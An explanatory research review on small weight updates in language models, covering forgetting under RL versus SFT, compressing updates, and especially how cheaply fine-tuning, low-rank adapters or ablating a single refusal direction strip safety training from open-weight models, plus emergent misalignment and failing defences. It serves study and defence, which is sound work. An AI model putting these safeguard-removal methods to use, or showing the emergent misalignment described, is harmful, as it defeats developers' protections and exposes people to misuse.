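The matrix F, called the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the model's output is to moving the weights in each direction. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of length 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second, a 10,000-fold difference between updates with the same norm. The most sensitive direction therefore determines how much the model's behaviour can change under a cap on the norm.

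Shenfeld and colleagues compared how well the two distances predict forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings for both RL and SFT, and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. When RL and SFT models scored the same on the new task, the RL models kept more of their old abilities.

To look for the reason, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. It first learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Further training on the digits then made it forget how to recognise clothing. For each possible predictor of forgetting, the researchers fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

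| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Size of the strongest direction of the weight update | 0.58 |
| Distance between weights, adjusted for sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Distance between internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Some networks whose weights moved a long way forgot less than others whose weights moved only a short way. Even the distance adjusted for sensitivity predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did, perhaps because its formula holds only for small updates. But these results come from a toy network. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence but no matching figures for weight distance.

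*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link. Across its models, training methods and data sets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains only about 27% of the variation. RL again caused less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence than SFT, but a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. KL divergence looks like a better guide to forgetting than weight distance, though perhaps not the law that Shenfeld and colleagues describe.

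Shenfeld and colleagues have a better-supported explanation for why RL moves the model less. RL samples answers that are already fairly likely under the model and makes the successful ones likelier, while SFT pulls the model towards text from elsewhere. A simple form of RL that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took all its text from other sources, behaved like SFT. In the toy network, SFT even forgot less than RL when it was trained on whichever correct labelling of the digits was closest to the model's original predictions. The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than the choice between RL and SFT, which agrees with what Mukherjee and colleagues found for sparsity.

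### Compressing a finished update

Because the changes from a single RL step are sparse, sending them to another computer takes little data. For a seven-billion-weight model, Miahi and Belilovsky replaced a 14-gigabyte copy of the weights with a 140-megabyte patch that gives exactly the same bf16 model. Hu, Zhao and colleagues made similar patches 60 to 101 times smaller than the full weights, for models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

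A finished update doesn't shrink nearly as much, because different weights change at different steps. The sparsest model in the table above, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 8.3% of its weights changed by the end of RL. Averaged over all the model's weights, an efficient code takes about 0.4 bits per weight to record which ones changed, and their new values take another 1.3 bits. This shrinks the update from 60 gigabytes to about 6.5, a factor of nine. For the long RL run in which only 36% of the weights stayed the same, the update shrinks by a factor of 1.4. After SFT on Qwen3-8B-Base, it shrinks by almost nothing.

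Compression can go further if the copy need not be exact. Shuttleworth and colleagues removed most of an update's strongest new directions with almost no loss of accuracy, so a large part of an update can be unnecessary for the new task. Zhu and colleagues instead froze some weights before RL. Training about 70% of the weights, leaving out large ones on the strongest directions, worked about as well as training all of them. Training only the half that contributes most to those directions worked worst.

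## How small a change removes safety training?

A model that refuses to explain how to commit fraud has usually learned a good deal about fraud in pre-training, and safety training later taught it when to withhold that knowledge. If the knowledge is still there, removing the refusals is a case of elicitation and should take only a small update. Researchers have found that refusals depend on a small number of weights and ranks, that a few directions control them, and that safety training affects only a small part of an answer. But researchers who looked for a part of the model used only for safety haven't found one.

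### Weights and ranks

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama 2's chat models for parts that serve only safety. These are hard to isolate because refusing also draws on general abilities. To turn down a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request and write a coherent reply, as well as recognise the harm. The researchers therefore estimated how much each weight contributes to refusing harmful requests and how much to following ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that matter only for refusing. They used a similar method to pick out directions, or ranks, within each weight matrix.

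In the seven-billion-weight model, these parts made up less than 3% of the weights, or fewer than 100 of a matrix's 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%). Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. After one of the low-rank changes, which had a rank of at most six in each matrix, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests when asked plainly, and with over 90% when the attacker also tampered with the prompt or the sampling. Its average score on six general language tests stayed at 58%.

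Some changes did more damage. Wei and colleagues treated a model as still useful if it averaged more than 50% on these tests. But all six tests offer a fixed choice of answers, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% therefore removes nearly 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success for the attacker, which would include nonsense.

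Excluding the weights that the model needs to follow ordinary instructions made a great difference. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, without excluding any, the average score fell to about 35%. It fell to 38% when they removed the single most important rank. Both scores are close to guessing. So refusals depend heavily on parts of the model that it also needs for other things, and the 3% is what remains after those parts are excluded.

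Three per cent is also small only as a share of the weights. In a seven-billion-weight model, it is about 200 million weights, far more than the few hundred trained numbers that improved maths scores. If the removed weights are of typical size, setting 3% of a matrix to zero is an update with a norm √0.03, or about 17%, of the original matrix's norm. That is larger than the 11% that Hu and colleagues measured for an adapter on GPT-3. The 3% figure describes how concentrated refusals are, and a much smaller update might still remove them.

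Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-relevant weights preserves refusals. They froze increasing shares of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions, which can erode refusals as a side effect. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
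|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve safety training when the model was fine-tuned on only 10 examples. With 100 examples, the model complied with 89% of harmful requests even though two-thirds of its weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

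### One direction and a few words

Refusals look even more concentrated in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tied refusal in many models to one direction in these activations. According to the summary of this finding in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025), removing the direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The finding concerns the signal that controls refusal and doesn't show how many weights help to produce it.

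Safety training also mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, this explains why a model is vulnerable when someone else supplies the opening of its answer.

A hypothetical example shows why so little has to change. Suppose a model would begin a compliant answer to some harmful request with probability 1/2, and safety training lowers this to 1/1,000 but leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged once the answer has begun. The harmful answer is now 500 times less likely. In the bit-counting used earlier for training data, the compliant opening of a training example now carries about 10 bits, up from 1 before safety training, while the later tokens carry no more than before. The model therefore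 has very little to learn in order to comply again.

### What safety training does to the weights

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied how a model comes to treat harmful requests differently. They built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with something to perform it on. Neither part is harmful by itself. For example, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. They trained a small language model on it, then used three safety-training methods to teach the model to give an empty answer to unsafe combinations.

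All three methods changed the weights of the feed-forward networks only slightly. The change pushed unsafe inputs towards the null space of a weight matrix W, which is the set of inputs x for which

Wx = 0

so that the matrix gives no output. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters in the activations, and the model became less sensitive to small variations in the unsafe ones. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B by comparing the pre-trained models with their chat versions.

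The simplest update with this effect has rank 1. If u is a direction of length 1 that marks unsafe inputs, take

W' = W − (Wu)uᵀ

The matrix now outputs zero for an input along u, and its output for an input at right angles to u is unchanged. It keeps nearly everything it could do before, and another rank-1 update would restore the rest. Real safety training is messier, but the example shows how a model can learn to refuse a task without losing the ability to do it.

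The mechanism also explains jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Jain and colleagues found that the activations for jailbreak prompts are similar to those for safe requests, so the change that handles unsafe inputs doesn't take effect.

The evidence from the small model is clearer than the evidence from Llama, because a chat model differs from its pre-trained version in all its post-training, and safety training is only part of that. Still, the results agree with those of Wei and colleagues, who found that the weights used to refuse requests and those used to follow ordinary instructions overlap less in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices.

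### Restoring refusals with one example

If harmful fine-tuning hides a model's refusals without erasing them, a small update should also bring them back. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, tested this by fine-tuning models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then training them further on a single refusal. These were the attack success rates:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
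|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| After training on one refusal | 0.0% | 16.4% | 10.0% |

The refusal was a short reply to a general question about bypassing security checks. It worked equally well after fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, and it still worked when the harmful data included a helpful answer to the same question. When the models had learned school maths alongside the harmful material, the single refusal lowered their maths scores by at most 0.1 points.

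Zhang and colleagues chose the refusal from 256 candidates with an algorithm that looked for the best recovery of safety with the least loss of performance on the new task. Harmful fine-tuning had raised a Llama 2 model's attack success rate to 95.2%. General refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%. Choosing one of 256 candidates adds only 8 bits of information, but "a single example" means a well-chosen one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed 10 examples because the hosted service required at least that many. That model had also lost less of its safety than the Llama 2 model. Fine-tuning on database queries had raised its attack success rate to 12.4%, and the 10 examples brought it down to zero.

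The weights probably didn't move far either. Zhang and colleagues trained for 10 passes over the single example, which is at most 10 steps. If they used Adam, 10 steps at their learning rate of 0.00002 would have moved each weight by at most about 0.0002, or 4% of a typical weight of 0.005.

All three models ended up refusing more harmful requests than they had originally, so the refusal example seems to push the model towards refusing in general rather than restore its earlier judgement. A related experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests this. They added a ready-made correction to the weights and varied its strength. The right strength restored safety, but above 1.2 times the standard strength, the model began to refuse many harmless requests too.

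### How low-dimensional is the correction?

Zhang and colleagues built this correction from the gradient of the loss on a safety example. They kept only the k strongest singular directions of the gradient in each weight matrix:

ΔW = −αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here η is the learning rate, α sets the strength, and σ, u and v come from the gradient's singular value decomposition. The main text puts the "intrinsic dimension" of safety below 20 and says k = 20 is enough to restore refusals. The appendix instead reports that refusals nearly matched their original level at k = 50.

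Both numbers are small compared with the thousands of directions in a matrix. Neither is an intrinsic dimension as Aghajanyan and colleagues use the term, because the directions come from the safety example itself rather than from a random projection. Here k is the rank of the update, and α is the only number left to adjust.

The gradient's low rank should also be interpreted with caution. The 20 strongest directions held between 86% and 95% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared singular values), depending on the model. But each token contributes only one column times one row to a matrix's gradient, so the gradient from a short example can't have high rank, whatever the example is about. Gradients from single general refusals overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with the average gradient from the whole safety set, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a better sign that refusals share a common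 direction. Even this overlap is hard to judge without knowing how much gradients from unrelated examples would overlap.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that recovery time doesn't depend on model size, in line with their finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within 10 passes. The number of steps in their bound grows in proportion to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log(starting excess loss / target excess loss)

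where r measures how many directions have substantial curvature, ℓ is the greatest curvature, and μ describes how steep the loss stays while it is above its minimum. The number of weights doesn't appear. However, the standard analysis of gradient descent gives a bound without r under the same conditions, and that bound is tighter. The proof therefore doesn't show that low rank is what makes recovery fast. The experiments are more convincing than the theory here.

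### Bad advice and a rank-1 adapter

Besides stopping a model from refusing, a small update can cause emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found this after training models to write insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then produced it with a single rank-1 adapter.

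Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-1 experiment on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. A rank-1 adapter on one matrix of that model has fewer than 20,000 trained numbers, or less than one for every 700,000 weights. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then asked it eight innocent questions on other subjects, and it gave harmful answers to some of them. A second language model judged the answers, and the researchers counted only those that were clearly misaligned and coherent.

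Emergent misalignment makes a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from removing its safety training. The misaligned model showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, so a test that measures only refusals could miss the misalignment.

Rao and colleagues doubt that the effect is as robust as earlier work implied. When they alternated between training on bad and good financial advice, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They also looked for an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction during training, which Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. They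 found one in the first round, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and it didn't return in later rounds.

These results weaken claims about how suddenly misalignment begins and how permanently it can be fixed. But Rao and colleagues still reproduced the basic effect, and the results come from one model, trained mainly on one kind of advice.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the effect in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models across 12 kinds of training data, which combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts. Good examples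 of almost any of the 12 kinds brought misalignment close to zero, whichever kind had caused it.

Askin and colleagues saw the same preference in artificial-language tasks where "misaligned" meant only the second of two equally sensible answers. The spread may therefore have little to do with harm and more to do with how models generalise. Askin and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that narrow harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misbehaviour than towards misbehaviour in one field. This could explain why a rank-1 adapter is enough, because pushing the model towards bad behaviour everywhere may be simpler than teaching it where to behave badly.

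### More than one direction

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) complicates the evidence for a single refusal direction. It compares Llama 3.1 8B's activations before and after training the model to resist jailbreaks, fits a matrix to the shift, and counts how many independent directions are needed to explain it.

With supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first 10 layers. The number needed then rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to one at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising to the last layer. In the later layers, the strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, while weaker directions responded to more specific features of a prompt, such as role-play or a fictional setting. In one example, the direction for fictional settings worked against the main refusal direction, which may partly explain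 why such framings help to get around refusals.

Pan and colleagues also compared their own directions with the usual refusal direction, the single direction that best separates refusals from compliance. The usual direction is found from pairs of prompts. In the early layers, several of their directions predicted refusal about as well as the usual one, although they were almost at right angles to it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the usual direction combines several signals.

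Llama 3.1 already had safety training, so Pan and colleagues measured only what their extra training changed, which leaves out any earlier learning about harm that stayed the same. Their result fits with Arditi and colleagues' finding if the weaker directions feed into a dominant one, because removing the dominant direction could then stop refusals.

### Does any subspace hold safety alone?

Ponkshe and colleagues tested the stronger idea that safety has its own subspace of the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights, they found the strongest directions of the difference between the pre-trained and aligned weights. If these directions are specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should change the weights along them more than useful fine-tuning does.

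They fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems in one run and harmful answers in another. They then projected each update onto the chosen directions:

ΔW_kept = PₖΔW

where Pₖ keeps the part of the update that lies along k chosen directions and discards the rest. As controls, they used random choices from the alignment directions, and directions from a random matrix. All three kinds of subspace kept the same share of an update's energy, and this share was about the same for harmful updates as for useful ones. By this measure, harmful fine-tuning doesn't favour the alignment directions.

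The effects on behaviour did differ, as the table shows for Llama 2 7B with half the directions kept. A language model scored harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Part of the update kept | Maths score after maths training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the aligned model) | 20% | 1.74 |
| Strongest alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| Random choice of alignment directions | 25% | 2.09 |
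| Directions of a random matrix | 25% | 2.15 |
| The whole update | 30% | 3.41 |

The strongest alignment directions made both kinds of fine-tuning more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to these directions whatever it is learning. When they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

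They also compared the strongest directions of different updates. The overlap between alignment and harmful fine-tuning was never the largest. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace, which the two should share because harmful fine-tuning removes the behaviour that alignment adds. In the main comparison, harmful and useful fine-tuning overlapped most. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for maths prompts.

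This is good evidence against a clean separation, but the table doesn't show that the alignment directions are neutral. In Llama 2 7B, they carried 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for the controls. For the rise in maths score, the figures were 60% and 50%. The alignment directions therefore had a bigger advantage for harmful training than for maths. The same was true of the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, while the gap was small or reversed in the other two models. (The maths scores are rounded to whole percentage points, so small differences mean little.)

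An aligned model has also learned to follow instructions, which could explain why its directions help with maths. To allow for this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained two pre-trained Llama models on safe answers only and repeated the tests, with similar results. But these models weren't very safe, so there was little safety for the tests to locate. The Llama 2 version scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 before safety training and 1.74 for Meta's chat model.

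### Why both sets of results can hold

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing one direction in the activations can turn refusals on or off. They call this local control, meaning that it works in a given model, at particular layers, on particular kinds of prompt. But they reject the idea that such a direction is a part of the model that serves only safety and stays fixed when fine-tuning changes the weights.

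Refusals can be easy to switch off and still depend on much of the model. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along one direction exceeds a threshold. Thousands of weights may help to set that activation, and most of them may have other uses. Lowering the activation stops the refusals, even if no group of weights is used only to produce it. Wei and colleagues' results fit this picture. More than half of the attention heads (the units that make up the attention modules) in their seven-billion-weight model carried enough information to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the most accurate heads stopped refusals less effectively than removing the weights that mattered only for safety.

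The two kinds of study also test different claims. Researchers can show that a small change is enough to remove safety training by finding one such change. A subspace that held safety alone would have to account for every update that removes refusals, including those that bypass the original mechanism. This is a demanding requirement, since the model in the freezing test lost its refusals even with two-thirds of its weights fixed.

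Ponkshe and colleagues' comparisons could miss a safety-specific direction that holds little of an update's energy, because they weight each direction by its share of that energy. If an update is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each holds only 0.02% of the energy, even if one of them determines whether the model refuses. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a large safety subspace than against a very small one.

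## Does a small update make a fine-tuning attack cheap?

A small update is enough to remove a model's safety training, but the update's size is only a small part of why the attack is cheap. Fine-tuning attacks are cheap mainly because they need so few examples and training steps. Shrinking the update saves a lot of memory and storage and up to a third of the computation, but it does little to reduce what an attacker spends on training data, skill and failed runs.

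### Memory and storage

During full fine-tuning, the computer keeps several numbers for every weight. In a common set-up with Adam, these are the weight itself in 16 bits (2 bytes), its gradient (2 bytes), a 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages of past gradients (4 bytes each). These add up to 16 bytes per weight, so a model with eight billion weights needs 128 gigabytes. Many accelerators, the chips that do this work, have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the job takes two.

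With an adapter, the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, and only the trained numbers need all 16. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives:

| What is trained | Trained numbers | Memory for frozen weights | Memory for trained numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 8 billion | none | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Rank-256 adapter | 700 million | 16 GB | 11 GB | 27 GB |
| Rank-1 adapter | 3 million | 16 GB | 48 MB | 16.05 GB |
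| 13 numbers | 13 | 16 GB | 208 bytes | 16 GB |

Nearly all of the saving comes from freezing the weights. Training 13 numbers instead of 3 million saves another 48 megabytes, or 0.3% of the total.

The totals leave out the activations, which the computer has to keep in memory until it has calculated the gradients. Raschka points out in a guide to LoRA that training an adapter still requires storing them. For a text of 2,048 tokens, storing just the inputs to each block of Llama 3.1 8B takes about half a gigabyte, ten times as much as everything the rank-1 adapter needs.

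Storing the frozen weights in fewer bits saves far more memory than shrinking the adapter further. A 70-billion-weight model needs 1,120 gigabytes for full fine-tuning by the count above, which is 14 accelerators, and 140 gigabytes just to hold its weights in 16 bits. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) puts the requirement for LoRA at 70 to 80 gigabytes with 8-bit weights and at least 35 with 4-bit weights, so a single accelerator can do the work.

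So adapters let more people fine-tune a large model. Thinking Machines estimate that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. But they still need hardware that can hold the model. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Holding them would take 20 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even if the update were only 26 bytes long.

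A small update reduces the storage an attack needs more than anything else. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that an adapter that removes Llama 3's refusals takes up less than 100 megabytes, and that anyone can add it to their own copy of the model. Sharing a complete altered copy of the 8B model would also be fairly easy, since it is 16 gigabytes. The small file helps most with very large models, and it mainly helps the people who download it.

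### Computation

Each training step does three things with a weight matrix. The forward pass multiplies the input by the matrix. The backward pass carries the gradient back through the matrix to the earlier layers, and also works out the gradient for the matrix's own weights. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, each of these takes N² multiplications per token. Thinking Machines point out that a frozen matrix avoids only the last of them. An adapter of rank R adds a little work of its own:

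full fine-tuning: 3N²

LoRA: 2N² + 6NR

With N = 4,096, LoRA needs 79% of the computation of full fine-tuning at rank 256, and 66.7% at rank 1. Removing the rank-1 adapter's own operations would reduce the total by less than 0.1%. A training step that updates 13 parameters therefore takes about as much computation as one that updates 3 million.

The gradient has to travel back through the whole model because a number in the first block affects the output through every later block. The compute needed therefore depends more on where the trained numbers are than on how many there are. If they were all in the last block, the backward pass could stop there, and the compute would fall towards that of the forward pass alone, which is a third of the compute for full fine-tuning. TinyLoRA has trained numbers in every block, so it doesn't get this saving.

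Each multiplication comes with an addition, so full fine-tuning takes about 6 operations per weight for every token, and training an adapter takes about 4. Take a generic training set of 150,000 tokens, such as 300 answers of 500 tokens each. One pass through it with an eight-billion-weight model and an adapter takes

4 × 8 × 10⁹ × 150,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ operations

and full fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10¹⁵. A modern accelerator can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so the adapter takes 12 seconds of accelerator time and full fine-tuning takes 18. At $3 an hour, that is 1 cent against 1.5 cents.

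RL takes much more compute than supervised fine-tuning, even when the update is tiny, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from. In Morris and colleagues' runs on school maths, which updated only 13 numbers, the model generated about 90,000 answers. If they averaged 300 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 250 times as many as the supervised run above. The ratio in accelerator time is probably higher, because generating one token at a time uses an accelerator inefficiently.

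Kulkarni and colleagues used a gradient-free search to find two numbers. This search needs no backward pass, so any machine that can run the model can do it. But the model has to answer a fresh batch of problems for each candidate, so the search still takes a lot of computation.

### Few examples and few steps

The 12-second run is short because the training set is small. A small set can be enough because removing refusals draws out abilities the model already has rather than teaching it new ones. The model has so little to learn that both the update and the training set can be small, and neither causes the other.

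If a developer made every small update fail, an attacker would have to train all the weights. For the eight-billion-weight model, the attacker would need a second accelerator and six more seconds of accelerator time. For a 70-billion-weight model, the attacker would need 14 accelerators instead of one or two, which would stop someone working on a home computer. Someone who rents machines by the hour would pay only slightly more. To make the attack expensive, a defence has to raise the number of examples or steps the attack needs.

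### What attacks have cost

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published an early demonstration of a fine-tuning attack in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so they did not have to supply the memory for training. According to Lermen and colleagues, training on a tiny set of harmful examples undid the model's safety training, and harmless data could weaken it by accident. The method also worked on the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model.

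Lermen and colleagues then did the same to larger open-weight models with one accelerator and a budget of under $200, which included the cost of generating the training data with another model. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests before the training and 0.6% afterwards. Its score on a broad test of knowledge went from 62% to 63%, so the training didn't seem to damage its general abilities. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and a human reader checked the answers for refusals the search had missed.

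A year later, Volkov removed refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70B model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. He also did this for the 8B model in half an hour on a free online service. These figures cover only the final training runs, and he measured success by whether the model tried to answer, not by the quality of the answer.

Volkov writes that LoRA cuts the number of trained parameters, and with it the cost of training, by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The operation count above contradicts the claim about cost, and so do his own timings. If training time depends on passing every token through the whole model, the 70B model should take 70/8 times as long as the 8B model, or 44 minutes, and he measured 45. Had the time depended mainly on the adapter, it should have grown roughly in line with the adapter's size. He reports that the time needed to remove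 safety training fell from hundreds of accelerator-hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024. Part of this drop came from software that speeds up any training, including an eightfold gain that he credits to a better way of computing attention.

Of the methods he covers, the one that uses the least compute involves no training. It finds the refusal direction by running the model on harmful and harmless instructions, then removes that direction from the weights, so it needs only enough compute to run the model.

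### Failed runs

The price of one successful run leaves out the attempts that came before it. Ordinary research gives an idea of how much these can add. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a harmless comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, reports that its experiments took 109 hours on rented graphics cards and cost $88.60 in total. The main experiment's training runs took 45 of those hours, and the rest went to pilots, follow-ups, data generation, set-up and downloads.

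The best evidence on attacks comes from *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes the search for settings that work. *TAMPERBENCH* tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights each. Six of the nine fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and one leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal representations while it runs. Nearly every pairing of a model and an attack was tried with 40 settings.

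They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing it was. They then kept the highest score among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit excludes models that no longer refuse but are too impaired to be of much use to an attacker. Without it, the highest-scoring version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning got 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, where guessing gets about 10%.

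With the condition in place, each of the 21 models reached at least 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. So runs fail often enough that an attacker has to search, but the search reliably succeeds.

The longest run that Hossain and colleagues allowed uses at most about 34 million tokens. If all 40 search runs on an eight-billion-weight model were that long, training adapters would take about 30 accelerator-hours, or $90 at the rate used above, and full fine-tuning would take 45 hours. The real figures must be lower because many runs were much shorter, though testing the model after each run adds some time. Even at the upper limit, the failed runs would cost about as much as the harmless study did.

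### Does a smaller update do less damage?

Across the 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning on harmful data reached an average score of 0.82 and LoRA reached 0.81, so training every weight gave the attacker almost no advantage. The strongest attack overall, which averaged 0.84, also used LoRA. It was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to respond to a particular jailbreak prompt. The LoRA adapters still had millions of trained parameters each, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attack would work with only a few hundred.

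A smaller update does not always take less computation. The attack that changed no weights took the most, seven to eight times as much as a fine-tuning attack, and it had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models in the main set.

One result suggests that LoRA can do more harm than full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on LLaVA, a family of models that read images as well as text. LLaVA's training data contained some harmful examples, and the LoRA versions complied with more harmful requests, although they were about as helpful otherwise. After the harmful examples were removed, the two methods gave similar results. The paper attributes the difference to LoRA learning more from a small amount of data. The result is old and the models are unusual, but it is another reason not to treat a small number of trained parameters as a safety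 measure.

### Who needs the skill

Volkov used standard fine-tuning methods, as did Lermen and colleagues. Choosing the settings takes some knowledge, although trying 40 of them can replace part of that knowledge. More importantly, only one person has to do the fine-tuning. Volkov notes that it took 20 days for someone to publish a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals, and after that anyone could download it.

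In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Hadley (2026) found that open-weight models altered in this way had almost no guardrails left against terrorist misuse. The developer can't recall such a model. For most people who misuse one, the attack therefore costs only a download and a machine to run it on. A defence that multiplied the attacker's costs by a hundred would do little for safety if one person still paid them and shared the model.

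### Models built to resist

Hossain and colleagues also attacked models whose developers had tried to make them resistant, including five versions of Llama 3 8B released by other researchers. The most resistant of the five, called TAR, had been trained against simulated attacks. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and more lenient marking raised the score to 24%. After harmful fine-tuning, the other four refused about as rarely as the undefended model did.

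Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the seven changed the average score under attack by at most 0.04 on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others left the Llama models close to useless, scoring 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, and still didn't prevent the harm. These results may understate what the defences can do, because the main tests used the default settings from each original paper. For one defence, they checked both the rebuilt version and the original code and found no benefit from either.

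Tuning the defences' settings helped against a much weaker attack, which used short training and only 2% harmful data. In that test, the Booster defence lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every tuned defence still let the score reach at least 0.82. A defence of this kind can raise the number of examples or steps an attacker needs, which mainly determines the cost of an attack, but an attacker with $90 could pay for far more of both.

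### Removing refusals and adding an ability

Everything so far concerns models that already contained the knowledge the attacker wanted. The harm is then limited by what the model can do. Under attack, the smallest Qwen3 base model had a lower average score than the eight-billion-weight version (0.76 against 0.84). Both refused at similarly low rates, but the smaller model's harmful answers were of lower quality. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 under a LoRA attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model, even though the larger model had fewer training examples and fewer trials.

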